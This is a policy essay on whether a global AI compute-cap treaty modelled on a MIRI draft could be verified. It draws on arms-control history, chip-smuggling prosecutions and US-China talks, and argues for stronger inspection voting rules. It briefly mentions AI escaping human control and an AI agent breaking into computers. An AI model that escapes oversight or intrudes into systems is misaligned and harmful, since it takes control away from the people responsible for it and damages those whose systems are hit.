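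Western governments got a strong hint of the secret Soviet biological weapons program in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat and were still telling American audiences so in 1988, when some scientists there found the story plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior scientist to defect, reached Britain in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet leadership kept denying the program, but the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992. Foreign inspectors have never seen the main military laboratories.

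The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In 1987 the same Soviet government and the United States agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. American inspectors watched the Soviets destroy 1,846 missiles, and a team lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk to check what left it. So for several years Moscow complied with a treaty that provided for inspections while violating another that did not. The missile inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile from 2008 onwards.

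This is about as close to a controlled comparison as arms control offers, but the two treaties differed in other ways. Missiles are large and easy to count, while a laboratory can regrow its bacteria from a single flask. Soviet leaders also badly wanted the American missiles out of Europe, which gave them a reason to comply. A hundred AI chips in an office would be easier to hide than a data center with 10,000, just as a flask is easier to hide than a missile factory.

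Foreign spies can partly make up for the lack of a free press. In September 2009, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. The plant did not begin enriching uranium until more than two years later. But digging a plant into a mountain takes years, which gives spies time to notice, while a government can put a thousand chips in an existing building.

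Closed societies can hide treaty violations for longer than democracies can, but democracies also keep secrets and sometimes refuse inspections. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and, from ordinary commercial parts, a small plant that could have produced anthrax. Officials called the work defensive, but government lawyers had disagreed about whether the Biological Weapons Convention allowed it. The newspaper found these projects within about four years, much faster than anyone exposed the Soviet program Biopreparat. In July 2001 the United States had rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention, partly to protect military and commercial secrets.

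### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

A government that wanted to cheat would need chips that did not appear on any register, and buyers in China have found ways to get them. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a small computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly gave manufacturers papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, but that some of the servers went to the Chinese government.

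One order in the indictment was for 27 H100 servers, at about $7.6 million. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, which would make 216 H100s, enough to reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 54 days. If Lui had spent all $300 million at the same price, he would have bought roughly 8,500 H100s, which could reach the limit in a day and a half.

An earlier case involves three people at the server maker Super Micro Computer and at least $2.5 billion worth of equipment. The group allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector, according to *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026). A co-founder of the company has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, treaty inspectors would have to choose servers at random and make them run a test, because counting the servers in a building would not be enough. In a similar case in Taiwan, nine people faced charges in September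 2026 over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Tom's Hardware).

The US government has since tightened its rules, and from November exporters need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). The rule would make Lui's alleged route harder to use, but it does not affect chips already in China.

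The smuggling cases show that large numbers of chips can cross borders with false papers. They are weaker evidence that China would cheat on a treaty, because the smugglers broke American laws that China never agreed to and regards as hostile. Under a treaty, China would have promised to register its chips in return for the same promise from the United States.

China also makes AI chips. Its companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they can buy with a licence, while they try to build their own industry. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying the Chinese companies are "probably many years behind". He had a political reason to say so because he was defending the administration's chip policy.

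Even if Bessent is right, older technology would be enough to break a compute cap. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Half a percent of those, or 1,000 chips, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days if each ran at 80 percent of an H100's speed. Inspectors in Chinese factories would therefore have to account for production to within half a percent.

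### An excuse for surveillance

After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council required all countries to treat terrorism as a serious crime but did not define it. China presented its repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, as part of the fight against terrorism. From 2017 it detained huge numbers of them on those grounds. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

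A government could misuse an AI ban by searching a dissident's laptop for illegal model weights, or keeping a scientist from travelling, and saying that it was only carrying out the treaty. Other governments would find it harder to object if they were monitoring researchers too.

China already has most of the surveillance a global ban would require and built it without a treaty, so having the ban as an excuse would probably change little there. The ban could matter more in poorer or partly free countries, where the government lacks money and equipment and might get both from its treaty partners.

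### What rulers might lose

Authoritarian rulers depend on controlling their country, so they have reason to fear AI that escapes human control. Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese officials have sometimes seemed less worried in private than this public statement suggests. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, they dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

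The mood had changed by May 2026, when American officials told the newspaper that both governments were alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. But Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, said Chinese officials see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". So some Chinese officials suspect that limits would favour the United States, even though some Americans think a ban would favour China.

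An unrestricted race to build autonomous AI might suit dictators even better than a ban. Dictators need soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse to obey. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Autonomous AI could take over much of the surveillance and some of the fighting, and it might never refuse. A ban would deny dictators this help only if it covered their security services, and outsiders could hardly check whether those services complied.

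### The inspection veto

The MIRI draft requires consensus on the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, and neither Article III nor Article X requires a suspected member to recuse itself. If American satellites spotted what looked like a hidden data center in Sichuan, China could block the inspection by voting no. The United States could do the same for a site in Nevada.

Both countries would formally have the same veto, but it would help China more, because Congress, the courts or the press might still expose the site in Nevada. The draft also has the same flaw as the Biological Weapons Convention, under which the Soviet Union could veto action on a complaint against itself.

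Adding members would not solve the problem under a consensus rule, because each new member could block inspections both of its own sites and everywhere else. Suppose each member independently approves 90 percent of justified inspections in other countries. A Council of two would then approve 81 percent of justified inspections in a country outside the Council, and a Council of five would approve only 59 percent.

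If China vetoed an inspection, Americans could not enter the suspected building, but the separate American verification effort could continue. Intelligence agencies could keep photographing the site and intercepting signals, and China would have promised not to interfere or deliberately hide anything. The United States would still have the technical body's data and, if China cooperated, interviews with Chinese researchers and auditors in some organisations.

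The draft gives the United States one peaceful way to apply pressure. American inspectors could refuse to approve any monitored training run in China until China opened the site. China could respond by refusing to approve any American runs. A government that cared more about its secret project than its lawful ones might accept a halt to both countries' monitored runs.

The next steps are sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or air strikes, which do not need the Council's approval. This arrangement is dangerous between two nuclear powers because the veto blocks inspection, the easiest way to find out that a suspicion is wrong, just when one side is considering force.

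Scher and colleagues chose consensus partly because they expect powerful countries to join only if the agreement suits their security interests. The United States would probably want a veto for its own military sites as much as China would.

### US-China talks in December 2026

Talks between the two governments are still far from addressing these questions. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected September's plan to produce a system for the governments to notify each other of accidents, not a broad agreement on how to govern AI. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, gave the example of an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

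Bessent described a slightly wider agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details or dates (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

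None of these reports mentions verification. The closest thing to a shared rule on autonomy is the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. The two governments also still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do. Checking compliance would be as hard as checking whether anyone really reviews a purchasing agent's orders.

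Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures. An incident channel could be one of those first measures. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries allow.

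### Rules that would narrow the gap

Earlier agreements offer better voting rules than the MIRI draft. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes both the accused country and its accuser from the vote on whether to stop a challenge inspection. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, five votes on an eight-member commission were enough to order Iran to open a suspected site. Iran, Russia and China together had only three.

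| Agreement | How an investigation or inspection of a suspected site gets approval | Can the accused country block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | The UN Security Council decides | Yes, if it is a permanent member |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | It goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object | No |
| Iran nuclear deal | Five of eight members vote for it | No |
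| MIRI draft | All Council members agree | Yes, if it is on the Council |

A country can still refuse to let inspectors in after members vote for an inspection, so the treaty also needs a penalty for refusal. Under the Iran nuclear deal, if a member complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, UN sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this rule to bring the sanctions back in 2025. If a country refused an inspection, an AI treaty could likewise suspend its approved training runs and chip imports until a majority of the other members voted to restore them.

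Iran largely kept to the 2015 nuclear deal until the United States withdrew in 2018. It gave up almost all its enriched uranium, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. But Iran accepted the terms under heavy sanctions, and nobody could put China or the United States under similar pressure.

The two superpowers might more easily accept a small quota of inspections. Each could have the right to inspect five sites a year in the other's territory, with no power for the Council to block the visits, and hosts could cover equipment unrelated to AI. If American intelligence had narrowed its search for a hidden cluster to ten buildings, five inspections would have a 50 percent chance of including the right one. A cheating state might move the chips between inspections, but the move might attract attention.

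Better physical checks would also reduce the advantage of a closed society. Suppose satellites, factory records and inspectors detect 30 percent of hidden projects in any country, while insiders and journalists independently expose half of those in an open country and a tenth of those in a closed one. The total chance of detection would be 65 percent in the open country and 37 percent in the closed one. If the physical checks detected 80 percent, the figures would be 90 and 82 percent. The closed country's advantage would shrink from 28 points to 8, even if its press became no freer.

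The treaty could make the ban less useful as an excuse for surveillance by requiring governments to track chips and leave most researchers alone. Countries that paid for enforcement elsewhere could refuse to fund cameras or software for monitoring people, and could ask for foreign observers in court when people are tried for forbidden research. China would probably turn the observers away, and it does not need the money. Poorer governments might accept both conditions in return for help with finding and registering their chips.
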